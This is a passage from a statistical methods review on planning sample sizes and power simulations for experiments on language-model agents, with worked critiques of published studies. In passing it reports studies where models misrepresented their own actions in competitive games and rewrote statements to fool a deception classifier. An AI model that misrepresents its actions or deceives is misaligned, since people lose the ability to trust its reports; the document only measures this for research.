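| 50 | 1 | 10.2 | 8% |
| 50 | 10 | 3.8 | 26% |
| 50 | 100 | 2.3 | 57% |
| 50 | Unlimited | 2.1 | 65% |
| 200 | 25 | 1.5 | 93% |
| 500 | 10 | 1.2 | 99% |

Increasing the runs per item from 1 to 100 on the same 50 items raises power a great deal, but even infinitely many runs would add only eight percentage points more. More runs reduce the run-to-run term, σ²/R, but not the between-item term, τ²/J. Designs with 50 items × 100 runs, 200 × 25 and 500 × 10 per condition all use 10,000 runs in total, yet power rises from 57% with 50 items to 99% with 500.

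*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of evaluations, the estimate of a model's average score is most precise when every evaluation uses a different item, while the estimate of the difference between two models is most precise when they share as many items as possible. The second result also suggests giving people and agents the same items. If both are easily influenced on a particular product pair, subtracting the human effect from the agent's effect item by item removes that shared variation.

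This assumes the researcher wants to generalise to new items. If the claim concerns only the J items tested, τ² drops out, the variance is σ²/(JR), and more runs keep reducing it. A shop with exactly 50 product pairs might reasonably use this variance, but a researcher who wants to know how an agent responds to best-seller labels in general would need the full formula.

### Dividing a budget between items and runs

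If new items cost nothing, the most efficient design is one run per condition on each of many items. But a researcher may have to write, check or license each item, and may also need people to respond to it. Let c_item be the cost of adding an item and c_run the cost of running an item once more in every condition. With J items and R runs per item in each condition, the total cost is J(c_item + R × c_run).

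For a fixed variance, J is proportional to τ² + σ²/R, so the cost is proportional to

(τ² + σ²/R)(c_item + R × c_run)

Only two terms in this product depend on R. One is τ² × c_run × R, which grows with R, and the other is σ² × c_item / R, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

R = √( (c_item / c_run) × (σ² / τ²) )

In the example, σ²/τ² is 0.5/0.0225, or about 22. If an item costs as much as 20 pairs of runs, the best R is about 21. Halving or doubling R raises the cost of reaching the same precision by only about 12%.

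The number of items then follows from Miller's sample-size formula for two models, A and B, and n questions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance between questions in the true difference between the models, the two σ² terms are their run noise, K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question, and δ is the difference to detect. Replacing the two models with one agent in two conditions turns ω² into τ² and σ_A² + σ_B² into σ². With R runs in each condition, the formula becomes

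J = 7.85 × (τ² + σ²/R) / δ²

Detecting an effect of 5 points with 80% power requires 228 items with 10 runs per condition, or 146 items with 21 runs. Even with unlimited runs, it requires 71 items.

In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the answers per question from 1 to 10 reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited answers would reduce it only to 6.6. However, Miller derives ω² = 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, and that correlation gives 1/12. With the correct value, the smallest detectable difference is 12.9 points with 1 answer per question and 6.8 with 10, and Miller's other example needs 727 questions instead of 969.

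#### Estimating the variances from a pilot

A pilot with at least two runs per item in each condition can supply the values of τ² and σ² used in the formulas. The variance of the runs within items gives σ². The variance of the item-level differences estimates τ² + σ²/R, so the researcher has to subtract σ²/R to get τ².

Items look more variable than they are if run noise isn't subtracted from the between-item variance. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) estimated the intraclass correlation (ICC) of GPT-4o's results on hard questions from GAIA, a test of agents that use tools. The estimate fell from 0.43 with two trials per question to 0.30 with 64, mostly because the paper's formula leaves run noise in the between-question variance.

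A short pilot can still help estimate the intraclass correlation (ICC). In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding problems, two or three runs on half of the problems predicted the ICC on the other half with an average error of about 0.1.

#### More than two levels

Some experiments have further levels to sample. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divided a fixed number of calls between items, prompt wordings and repeats on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the method sampled new items first and added new wordings after using all 200 available items. A strategy that sampled only items stopped improving at that point, and reallocating the calls roughly halved the error.

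*Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) studied agents that look up documents before answering. Its audit had 96 questions, two search sessions per question and five readings of the evidence from each session. Extra readings cannot correct for an unlucky search, just as extra runs cannot correct for an unusual item. The variance of the average has one term per level:

σ_question²/Q + σ_session²/(QT) + σ_reading²/(QTR)

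Q is the number of questions, T is the number of sessions per question, and R is the number of readings per session. The same structure occurs whenever a judge model scores each run several times.

A researcher can also choose which tasks to repeat as the results come in. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats selected tasks and uses the disagreement between runs to bound the error. With 1,100 outputs per configuration on a coding benchmark, its confidence intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 cases, by a median of 30.6%.

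### How much agents vary between runs

Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 coding problems, with two prompts. On average, about 80% of problems had the same result all five times. The median intraclass correlation was 0.74, so most of the variance lay between problems. Even unlimited repetition would therefore have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%.

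Pooling runs as if they were independent can make an interval too narrow or too wide. In one leaderboard analysis, treating a model's 495 runs on 99 problems as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for estimating performance on new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for performance on those 99. With intervals that allowed for clustering, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

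Tasks with several steps can produce more noise. Mustahsan and colleagues found ICCs of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and 0.50 to 0.74 on a test of retrieving and combining facts. The lowest value came from GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, where about 70% of the variance was between repeated attempts at the same question.

These ICCs describe variance in scores, but a behavioural experiment needs the variance of an effect. The two can differ greatly, since items that differ widely in difficulty may respond similarly to a treatment. The advice to run each item once or twice makes sense when items account for most of the variance in scores, but it may give too few runs to measure an effect. Zhou and colleagues could detect a difference between their two prompts only if it was about 5 points or more. This gives a rough estimate of 18 points for the standard deviation of the differences on individual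 problems, including run noise.

#### Nine runs for two points

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is the largest study of repeated agent sessions. It contains 60,000 sessions in which agents tried to fix real software bugs, using three open-weight models, two sets of tools and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Each configuration attempted the same 500 tasks ten times, and the standard deviation of its score across the ten passes was between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points.

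A run is one full pass through all 500 tasks. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a 2-point gain with 80% power takes about 9 runs per agent, or 4,500 sessions, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36 runs. The textbook formula gives the same numbers. For the 2-point gain, it gives 2 × 2.80² × (1.5/2)² = 8.8, which rounds up to 9.

These figures apply only to those 500 tasks. If the true difference between two agents varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error for new tasks could not fall below 30/√500 = 1.3 points, however many passes the study made. The study could not then reliably detect a general difference smaller than about 3.8 points.

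Results still vary between runs when the temperature is set to zero. In theory the model then always picks its most likely next word, but rounding and the way servers group requests cause small differences, which grow as the session continues. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points at that setting. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the behaviour under study. One agent solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

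Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, and shows that doing so can move variance from runs to items, where repeating runs cannot reduce it. If the agent's answer is a single word, it is better to read the model's probability for each choice directly, which removes run noise. This does not work for an agent that reasons or browses before it chooses.

#### Sessions that never finish

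The same problem appears in newer models. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents four scientific tasks and varied their instructions, time limits and underlying models, running every configuration five times. In 42% of cases, the same configuration finished on some runs but not on others. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, 53.9% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs of the same configuration.

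The remaining 46.1% is an ICC whose clusters are configurations. A high value is desirable here because the aim is to tell configurations apart. Averaging five runs raises the share of variance that reflects real differences between configurations from 46% to about 81%, which fits the paper's conclusion that about five runs are enough for a reliable comparison.

Excluding unfinished sessions can bias the estimate of a treatment effect. Wiedmann and colleagues found that giving agents more time made them more likely to finish, but lowered the average score of finished runs for the small and medium models. If a cue also changes how often a shopping agent completes a purchase, comparing only completed purchases can create a false effect or hide a real one. Researchers can keep every run in the comparison by deciding, before seeing the results, to count an unfinished session as a failure to choose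 the cued product.

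## Building and running the simulation

The variance formulas in the previous section work for balanced designs analysed with one average difference per item. Real experiments often have failed sessions and language models that differ in how strongly they respond. A simulation can handle these complications by generating data that include them and then applying the planned analysis.

### The procedure

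In the outline below, a "truth" is a set of assumed true effects, such as 13 points for the agent and 10 for people.

```
fix the estimand, test, threshold and fallback analysis   # before any data
S = 1000                            # artificial datasets per setting

for each design:                    # numbers of items, runs, language models
  for each truth:                   # the null first, then the alternatives
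    repeat S times:
      agent_data = generate(design, truth.agent, variances)
      human_est  = normal(truth.human, human_se)     # new draw every time
      result     = planned_analysis(agent_data, human_est, human_se)
      save result.reject, result.estimate, result.failed
    report share of rejections, average estimate, share of failures
```

The estimand is the exact quantity the study sets out to estimate, such as the average change in one named agent's choices over all product pairs in a catalogue. Researchers choose the estimand and the test first because, as Card and colleagues point out, the test determines how much detail the artificial data need. For a t-test on item averages, it is enough to simulate a plausible spread of averages, but a model fitted to single runs requires plausible data for each run.

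The simulation loop has to run the same analysis the researcher will use on the real data, including any correction for multiple tests. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion between agents, used the same regression in its simulation as in its main analysis and divided the 5% significance threshold by 216 for its most detailed comparisons. At that threshold, 80% power requires about 2.6 times as many independent observations as at 5%.

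The program draws a new human estimate in every repetition, because entering the published figure as a constant would treat the human effect as known exactly. If the human study is already finished, the program can instead hold its estimate fixed and draw the true effect, which is still unknown, around that estimate. Both versions give the same power for a test of the difference, as long as the program sets the agent's true effect relative to the human true effect. If the researcher has yet to recruit people, the program should also generate their responses, with a random intercept and a random treatment effect for each person.

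Saving the effect estimate from each simulated experiment, as well as whether the test rejected the null hypothesis, shows how much significant results would overstate the effect if power is low. Card and colleagues count a rejection as a success only if the estimate also has the assumed sign.

Complex statistical models sometimes fail to converge, so the simulation needs a rule for handling failed fits. Leaving those datasets out makes power look higher than it is. If 100 of 1,000 fits fail and 720 of the other 900 reject the null hypothesis, power is 80% among the successful fits but 72% overall. The researcher can count failures as non-rejections or have the program switch to a simpler analysis, provided the real study will handle failed fits the same way.

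### Ratings from several language models

The first data-generating model is for an experiment in which several language models rate the same items with and without a treatment. The rating of item j by language model m in run r is

y = b + u_j + v_m + (d + s_j + t_m) × x + e_jmr

Here x is 1 with the treatment and 0 without it, b is the average rating without the treatment, and d is the average treatment effect. The random intercepts are u_j for items and v_m for language models. The random treatment effects, s_j and t_m, are the random slopes from the previous section, and e is run noise. The program draws each random term from a normal distribution with mean zero and its own standard deviation.

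Leaving out the random treatment effects, s and t, is the most damaging simplification. Suppose each of 10 language models rates 50 items twice in each condition. Run noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average effect is 0.2, and the treatment effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 between items and also between language models. The estimated effect then has a standard error of 0.082, but it would appear to be 0.045 if the simulation left out the random treatment effects. The table uses the normal approximation to show the results a simulation would give.

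| Random treatment effects in the data | Random treatment effects in the analysis | False positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5% | 68% |
| Yes | No | 29% | 91% |
| No | No | 5% | 99% |

A simulation that leaves them out of both the data and the analysis produces the bottom row, which looks excellent. But if real effects vary, a study with that analysis will have the false positive rate of the middle row. The simulation cannot reveal this problem because its data lack the variation that the analysis ignores. With only ten language models, a suitable small-sample test would have somewhat less power than the 68% in the top row.

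In lme4, the usual R package for mixed-effects models, the formula `rating ~ cue + (1 | item) + (1 | model)` includes only random intercepts, while `rating ~ cue + (1 + cue | item) + (1 + cue | model)` adds random treatment effects. If the conclusion concerns only the ten language models tested, the program should keep their effects the same in every simulated dataset and omit the random treatment effect for language models. Some treatments also work unusually well for one language model on one kind of item, which requires another random term for each combination.

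### Choices between two products

The second data-generating model is for one agent that makes repeated yes-or-no choices, such as whether to buy a particular product, with and without a cue. Each item has its own probability of being the agent's choice:

p0_j ~ Beta(α, β)

log-odds(p1_j) = log-odds(p0_j) + L + s_j

k0_j ~ Binomial(R, p0_j) and k1_j ~ Binomial(R, p1_j)

The program draws p0_j, the agent's probability of choosing product j without the cue, from a beta distribution. The cue adds L plus a random, item-specific amount s_j to the log-odds of that choice. The program then draws how many times the agent chooses each product in R runs per condition, and analyzes the item differences with the one-sample t-test described in the previous section.

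A researcher can set α and β from an average probability and an ICC. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the ICC of this model as 1/(α + β + 1), so α + β = 1/ICC − 1. Multiplying this sum by the average probability gives α, and the remainder is β. An average of 50% and an ICC of 0.5 give α = β = 0.5. About 41% of products then have a probability below 10% or above 90%, which is realistic for an agent with firm preferences. In five runs without the cue, the agent would choose about a quarter of the products every time and another quarter not at all.

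These firm preferences make it easy to simulate the wrong effect size. A cue with an odds ratio of 1.49 raises a probability of 50% by 9.9 points, but its average effect over this population of products is only 5.0 points, because probabilities near 0% or 100% hardly change. An average effect of 9.9 points requires an odds ratio of 2.23.

Adding a fixed number of percentage points to every probability has a similar problem, because some results would exceed 100%. *Inter-Agent Influence* used additive effects and clipped the probabilities to between 1% and 99%. With the population of products described here, the same limits would reduce a nominal 10-point effect to an average of about 8.4 points. The solution is to generate a very large number of items once, average p1 − p0 over them, and report power for that average instead of the nominal effect.

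Even if the odds ratio is exactly 2.23 for every product, the effects in percentage points vary between products, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. With 50 products and five runs per condition, the variance formula gives a power of about 85%. A first version of the program with s_j set to zero should give nearly the same figure, which provides a check for programming mistakes. Adding variation through s_j will lower the power.

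With only one run per condition, a simpler model is enough. Card and colleagues describe one for McNemar's test, which uses only the items whose outcome differs between two conditions. The model's inputs are the expected difference between conditions and the expected rate of agreement. If the agent makes the same choice with and without the cue for 80% of products, and the cue raises the share of products it chooses by 9.9 percentage points, then it chooses about 15% of products only with the cue and 5% only without it.

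### Setting the parameters

A pilot with repeated runs can supply the variances, but the estimates are poor if the pilot is small. One remedy is to plan with the upper end of a confidence interval. When the variance between items is estimated from 20 items, the true variance is below about 1.4 times the estimate with 80% confidence. For a variance estimated from five language models, the multiplier is 2.4. These figures assume normally distributed effects.

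The ICC also depends on the type of agent. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested agents on customer-service tasks and fitted a beta distribution to two early sets of results. They estimated κ at 1.39 for an agent that succeeded 40% of the time and 0.42 for one that succeeded 81% of the time. If κ is the sum of α and β, as is usual, the ICCs were 0.42 and 0.70. Yang and Shi used a κ of 0.91, roughly the average of the two estimates. Running the simulation with each estimate as well would have shown how much this choice affected the results.

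A researcher without pilot data can use earlier studies or repeat the simulation over a range of assumptions. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, takes the second approach. Its simulation assumes 8 prompts and 3 language models per condition and varies the number of repeated queries from 3 to 40. The paper repeats the calculation with different assumed averages and spreads for the number of brands mentioned, so each recommended number of queries comes with the assumptions under which it holds.

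Researchers who resample old data don't have to choose a distribution. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had language models rate how monetary gains and losses would feel. To choose a sample size, they drew smaller samples from an earlier dataset of 60 simulated participants per language model and measured how precise the results were at each size. They chose 30 participants, because doubling the number would have reduced the typical standard error by only 0.5% of the parameter's value. The method assumes that responses to the new prompts vary as much as responses to the old ones did, an assumption they did not test. Resampling participants also cannot show how results would vary across language models that nobody has run.

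The researcher should not also take the effect size from the pilot, because pilots that lead to full studies tend to overestimate it, as published studies do. If no better source exists, the researcher should also run the simulation at smaller effect sizes, such as 75%, 50% and 25% of the pilot estimate.

### Running the null first

Before estimating power, the researcher should make the null hypothesis true in the simulation and check that the test rejects it about 5% of the time. A test that rejects a true null hypothesis too often will also reject a false one often, so it will look powerful. To make the null hypothesis true for a test of a difference, the researcher should give agents and people the same average effect. For an equivalence test, the two average effects should differ by exactly the margin, where a false claim of a match is most likely. Effects should still vary between items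 and language models in these runs, or the check will miss the error in the middle row of the earlier table.

Yang and Shi's simulation shows how a biased test can appear to perform well. They compared single agents with teams of agents and asked whether the gain from using a team shrinks as the single agent gets better. The obvious analysis, regressing the gain on the single agent's score, is biased because a lucky set of runs raises that score and lowers the gain. The slope therefore tends to be negative even when there is no relationship. The simulation had 400 artificial studies per setting, each with 18 combinations of language model and task domain. The table gives the share of studies in which the 95% confidence interval for the slope was entirely below zero.

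| Measure of the single agent's ability | No true slope | Slope of −0.10 | Slope of −0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in the same domain | 20% | 67% | 99% |
| Score in the other two domains | 7% | 37% | 74% |

The first test appears far more powerful, but much of that advantage comes from its higher false positive rate. Yang and Shi chose the second test. Its false positive rate of 7% is still too high, because a correct 95% interval should fall entirely below zero in only 2.5% of studies where the true slope is zero.

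The simulation would have been inadequate even with a correct false positive rate. It included random variation between tasks but no random term for combinations of language model and item type, so it assumed that no model was unusually good or bad at working as a team in a particular domain. In the real data, such differences dominated. The estimated slope was −0.41, with a 95% interval from −1.51 to 0.68, far too wide to detect a slope of −0.20. The final analysis also had 12 combinations instead of 18.

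### How many artificial datasets

A simulated power is an estimate from a finite number of datasets, so it has its own standard error. With S datasets and a true power of p, it is

√(p(1 − p) / S)

At 80% power, the standard error of the power estimate is 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 simulated datasets and 0.4 with 10,000. *The Dice Roll Method* used 200 datasets per setting, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points. With that few, the true power could easily be 75% or 85% when the estimate is 80%.

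marginaleffects' *Power Analysis*, a tutorial for an R package, contains an accidental demonstration. It simulates a trial with 100 people and an effect of 0.2 standard deviations three times, with 500 datasets each, and gets a power of 18%, 19% and 17%. The design was identical each time, and the normal approximation gives 17%. A researcher who took the highest of several such figures would be choosing luck.

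The same formula sets the tolerance for the null check. With 1,000 datasets, a correct test will usually reject in 3.6% to 6.4% of them, and *A Goodness-of-Fit Test for Mixed-Effects Logistic Regression* (2026) used these limits to judge its results. With 10,000 datasets, the range narrows to 4.6% to 5.4%, so a 6% rejection rate, which passes with 1,000 datasets, would fail.

A sensible approach is to compare many designs with 500 or 1,000 simulated datasets each, then run the chosen design with 10,000, both with the expected effect and with no effect. Card and colleagues' simulations took only minutes on a laptop, but mixed-effects models are slower. If one fit takes two seconds, 10,000 fits take over five hours, so a t-test on item averages is useful for the initial comparison. The lower end of the confidence interval for simulated power is a cautious figure to report. *Language-Conditioned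 Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a protocol for comparing how efficiently language models work in different languages, reports a lower limit of 90.1% for its least favourable set of assumptions.

### Three published simulations

#### People and a language model trying to fool a lie detector

The most complete of the three is in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026). People and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, rewrote statements to fool a program that classifies statements as truthful or deceptive. Some had to make truthful statements look deceptive, and others had to make deceptive statements look truthful. The simulation estimated power to detect an interaction, in which the gap between people and Llama depends on the task.

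The researchers fitted a statistical model to a pilot with 386 attempts, then simulated 1,000 datasets for each sample size. They did this once with the pilot's statements and topics, and once with 262 statements and a varying number of topics. With the interaction set to zero, the false positive rate was close to 5% in both versions. They then repeated the simulation with smaller effects.

| Assumed interaction | Pilot's statements | Varying topics |
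|---|---|---|
| Pilot estimate | 93% with 456 attempts | 96% with 524 |
| 75% of it | 80% with 608 | 79% with 524 |
| 50% of it | 80% with 1,216 | 87% with 1,310 |
| 25% of it | Below 80% at every size tested | Below 80% at every size tested |

The team aimed for 650 attempts, allowing for about 10% exclusions, and collected 660. They excluded 24%, which left 501. Scaling the simulated results to that sample size gives only about 40% power to detect an effect half the size of the pilot effect. The analysis also used a significance threshold of 1% instead of the simulation's 5%, which lowers the power to about 20%.

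The interaction was very large. People were better at making truths look false, while Llama was better at making lies look true. The estimate was 13 standard errors from zero, compared with the 3.5 or so that the pilot implied at this sample size. Reducing a pilot effect guards against overestimating the true effect, but this pilot had underestimated it, so the study turned out not to need that protection.

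Another of the team's planned tests treated bootstrap resamples as independent observations, the same mistake as in the annotator study described earlier. A null simulation could have revealed the error. Pfründer and colleagues noticed it after registering their study and replaced the test.

#### Configuration files for coding agents

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested whether the layout of an instruction file affects how often a coding agent obeys it. The instruction was to begin every function with a particular comment. Each condition had 50 sessions, spread evenly over five coding tasks. McMillan estimated power with simr, an R package that simulates data from a fitted mixed-effects model.

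For a 15-point change in compliance, power was at least 98% for all four features of the file. For a 10-point change, it was 99% for both the position of the instruction and a contradictory instruction elsewhere, 82% for the number of files, and 70% for file size. McMillan attributes the low figure for file size to a test with more degrees of freedom, but the test for position had even more, so there must be another reason. None of the four features had a detectable effect.

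The simulation's parameters came from the study's own main data, so it describes what the finished study could detect and was not used to plan it. However, the assumed 10- and 15-point changes did not depend on the observed effects, which avoids the circular practice of calculating power from the result itself.

The statistical model had random intercepts for sessions and tasks but no random treatment effects. This matters if treatment effects vary between tasks, as another effect in the study did. Each additional function in a session lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁹. But when McMillan estimated this trend separately for the three longer tasks, the slopes were 0.005, −0.046 and −0.185 on the log-odds scale, so the trend was absent in one task and strong in another. A simple t-test on those three slopes gives a p-value of about 0.3, so the data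 are only weak evidence of a trend in coding tasks in general, even though they are strong evidence about these tasks. If the effects of file layout vary between tasks in the same way, the power figures also hold only for the five tasks tested.

#### Persuading people in a quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a right or wrong answer. The team used a pilot with 35 participants to roughly estimate how hard the questions were. They assumed, rather than estimated from the pilot, that the language model would raise compliance by 10% and human persuaders by 5%, then simulated 1,000 runs of the experiment with the preregistered test.

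The assumed gap corresponds to a d of about 0.27. In the simulations, asking each participant ten questions was also an efficient use of money, so the team doubled the number from the five in the pilot. They do not report the resulting power, but by the textbook formula, 354 quiz takers in each group give about 95% power. The final gap was 7.6 percentage points, or a d of about 0.38. This is the best of the three examples to follow when choosing an effect, because the pilot's small sample could not inflate the assumed gap. The main test compared participants' average compliance, so the result generalises to other people answering these questions with this language model as the persuader.

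### Software and preregistration

The simr package is the quickest way to simulate power for mixed-effects models. It takes a model fitted with lme4 and lets the researcher change the effect size or add clusters before simulating. It uses the fitted model's random effects, so if a pilot model has only random intercepts, the treatment effect will be the same in every cluster of the simulated data.

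DeclareDesign, another R package, suits designs that need a custom data-generating model. The researcher declares the model, the estimand and the estimator separately, and the package reports bias and the coverage of confidence intervals as well as power. Its `redesign` function repeats the simulation over a range of sample sizes and effects. The package can also compare analyses. In an example from marginaleffects with 100 observations, adjusting for two strong covariates halved the standard error and raised power from 8% to 15%. Card and colleagues provide notebooks for comparing language models. The paired-choice model above needs only a few dozen lines of code in any programming language with random number generators.

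The finished program is a good basis for preregistration because it already contains the whole analysis. Researchers should register it with its parameters and random seed, and run it on artificial data to check that it works. Lin also recommends fixing the unit of analysis, the rule for stopping data collection and the correction for multiple tests in advance, and stating which language models, versions and dates the conclusions will cover. The preregistration of an agent study should also include the human benchmark with its standard error, any margin, the random effects, the fallback for failed fits, and the treatment of unfinished sessions.

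The *Language-Conditioned* protocol uses separate items for the pilot. Researchers may use the pilot to test the equipment and estimate how results depend on one another, but not to select the hypotheses or their direction. The protocol also fixes the number of simulations and the rules for judging convergence before the main data collection.

Registering an interpretation that depends on the simulated power is risky. Yang and Shi planned to treat a non-significant result as evidence that the slope was shallower than 0.20. The confidence interval from the real data included far steeper slopes, so they reported the question as unresolved. A registered rule based on that interval would have led to the same conclusion without relying on the simulation's assumptions.

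## Where standard power formulas go wrong with language models

Most researchers who plan an agent study still take the sample size from a formula or a power calculator. The arithmetic is usually right, but the formula is often meant for a different question from the one they are studying. The published methods usually give enough detail to show the mismatch.

### Effect sizes taken from a label

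Power calculators require an effect size, and many researchers enter a conventional value of Cohen's d: 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for a medium one or 0.8 for a large one. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* used 0.8 to plan comparisons between agents and people in an inspection game, where an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to check. With seven comparisons and a significance threshold of 0.7%, the calculation gave about 36 agents per group. The study ran 49 to 100 agents per group and compared each group with 67 people.

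Five of the seven groups earned 1.0 to 6.4 standard deviations less than people, and the sample was more than large enough to detect differences of that size. The other two differences were not significant. GPT-4.1, when prompted to predict its opponent's move before choosing, earned 0.31 standard deviations more than people, and GPT-5 earned 0.26 less. The power to detect a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations was only about 14% for GPT-4.1 and 21% for GPT-5. GPT-5's result would pass an equivalence test only with a margin of more than about 0.52 standard deviations. The plan therefore supports claims about large differences from people, but the data cannot show that either of these two agents plays as well as people do.

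The plan also counts each run as a participant. But all the agents in a group used the same model and prompt, and every model except GPT-5 ran at a temperature of zero. A group of fifty agents is therefore one agent run fifty times, and the result generalises to further runs of that agent in the same game.

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* planned for an effect of 0.3 on a different scale, Cohen's h, which measures the gap between two proportions:

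h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

An h of 0.3 can mean a rise from 50% to 65% or from 5% to about 13%, so the "small-to-medium" label does not show how much behaviour changes. The calculation gave 138 trials per condition, which is right for a one-sided test at the 5% level, but a two-sided test at that level would need 175.

The study used one-sided tests, with directions stated in advance, and ran 144 trials per condition. The formula gives 82% power for that design. But for each model, the study compared a competitive game with two others and applied Holm's correction, which tests the smaller of two p-values at 2.5%. At that threshold, power falls to 72%, and the study would again need 175 trials per condition.

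This plan supports separate claims about each model in the games tested. The results depend on the particular payoffs but not on one ordering of the prompt's contents, because the 144 trials covered 48 orderings three times each. Counting significant models can miss real effects. Eleven of the 18 models misrepresented their actions significantly more often in the competitive game than in one where every payoff was zero. Even if all 18 had a true effect of 0.3, we would expect only about 15 to reach significance before correction, so some of the other seven may also have a true effect.

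Both studies could have based their power analyses on the smallest change that would alter their conclusions, expressed in points earned or percentage points, and used the same test and threshold as in the final analysis.

### Choices that hardly vary

Agents sometimes choose the same option almost every time. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) sent 3,600 browser-operating agents to a simulated grocery shop. Each agent chose between two products in six categories. In one condition, the shop presented one product in each pair as having the highest customer satisfaction. Agents picked that product about 96% of the time with reasoning switched off and 98% with high reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it every time.

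If an agent makes the same choice in 100 out of 100 independent runs, the estimated variance is zero and the usual confidence interval runs from 100% to 100%. The agent might still choose differently one time in fifty. An exact 95% interval, calculated from the binomial distribution, runs from 96.4% to 100%.

Logistic regression has a related problem called separation. The model estimates effects on the log-odds scale, where a probability of 100% corresponds to infinity. When the observed rate in a condition is 100%, the fitting algorithm keeps increasing the coefficient until it meets a stopping rule, and often reports an estimate of about 20 with a standard error in the thousands. A standard test divides the estimate by its standard error, so the largest possible effect can appear non-significant.

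Separation can also distort a power simulation. An agent that picks the cued product 98% of the time has a 36% chance of picking it in all of 50 independent choices. If the program counts the resulting failed fits as non-rejections, simulated power can fall as the assumed effect grows.

Halimeh and colleagues avoided this with a Bayesian model whose weakly informative prior makes extremely large coefficients unlikely. The prior has little influence when choices vary, but it partly determines the estimate when every choice is the same. For conditions at 100%, Halimeh and colleagues therefore based their conclusions on the end of the interval that the data determine. Exact tests and penalised logistic regression are alternatives.

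Even with a suitable model, a given odds ratio is harder to detect when the starting probability is close to 100%. In the satisfaction condition, high reasoning multiplied the odds of choosing the endorsed product by 1.71. Detecting that effect with 80% power takes about 220 independent choices per group if the starting probability is 50%, but about 1,840 if it is 96%. Assuming 50% when the true value is 96% would therefore give a sample about eight times too small.

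Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the endorsed product 100% of the time both with and without reasoning, so no analysis of this experiment can show whether reasoning changes its response. Making the endorsed product more expensive or lower in quality could bring that rate below 100%. The researcher would then be measuring the effect of the endorsement when price or quality favors another product, and would need human data from the same task.

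A model fitted to near-constant choices may be unsuitable for simulation. In the inspection game, DeepSeek chose to work in only 1.4% of trials without the prediction prompt. A reinforcement-learning model fitted those choices better than the alternative models, but the agent it simulated worked in 66% of trials. Before using a fitted model to estimate power, a researcher should check that its simulated choices resemble the real ones.

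### Normal approximations in small samples

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against normal-approximation error bars for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred datapoints. These error bars rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. In their small-sample tests, the error bars were usually far too narrow. They consider the same methods appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of examples.

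Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of choosing the cued product, and a researcher observes one choice on each of 20 independent items. If the agent chooses the cued product 19 times, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 85% to 105%. An upper limit above 100% is obviously wrong, but another problem is easier to miss. The agent will choose the cued product on all 20 items 36% of the time, and the interval then has zero width and misses the true value. Overall, the interval contains the true value only about 64% of the time.

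For 19 successes out of 20, a Wilson interval, which allows for the uncertainty in the variance, runs from 76% to 99%. To test for a difference between conditions, a researcher can use a permutation test, which randomly swaps the condition labels within each item and recalculates the effect. For both methods, the sample size is the number of independent items, not the number of runs.

### Too few trials per test

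A study can have thousands of trials in total but only a few for each test. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had four models complete ten behavioural experiments in a web browser, ten times each. It tested every session separately for patterns that people reliably show, such as a preference for saving law-abiding people over lawbreakers in moral dilemmas.

In the human data, people spared the lawful group 68% of the time. Detecting that preference with 80% power takes about 50 trials, but each session had six. With six trials, a one-sided test is significant only if the agent spares the lawful group every time. Under random choice, the chance of that is 1/64, while the chance of sparing the group at least five times is 7/64. An agent with exactly the human preference would spare the group all six times in only about 10% of sessions (0.68⁶).

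Another test in the same experiment had only four trials. Random choice would produce a perfect score with probability 1/16 (6.25%), so the test could never reach significance at the 5% level. Fernandez and colleagues found this when they checked the benchmark's power, and they removed the test. Their scoring code now calculates the smallest p-value each proportion test could produce and marks the test as impossible to run if that value is too high. Researchers can do this check before collecting data.

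Trials within a session may also depend on one another. The benchmark adjusts its proportion tests with an effective sample size:

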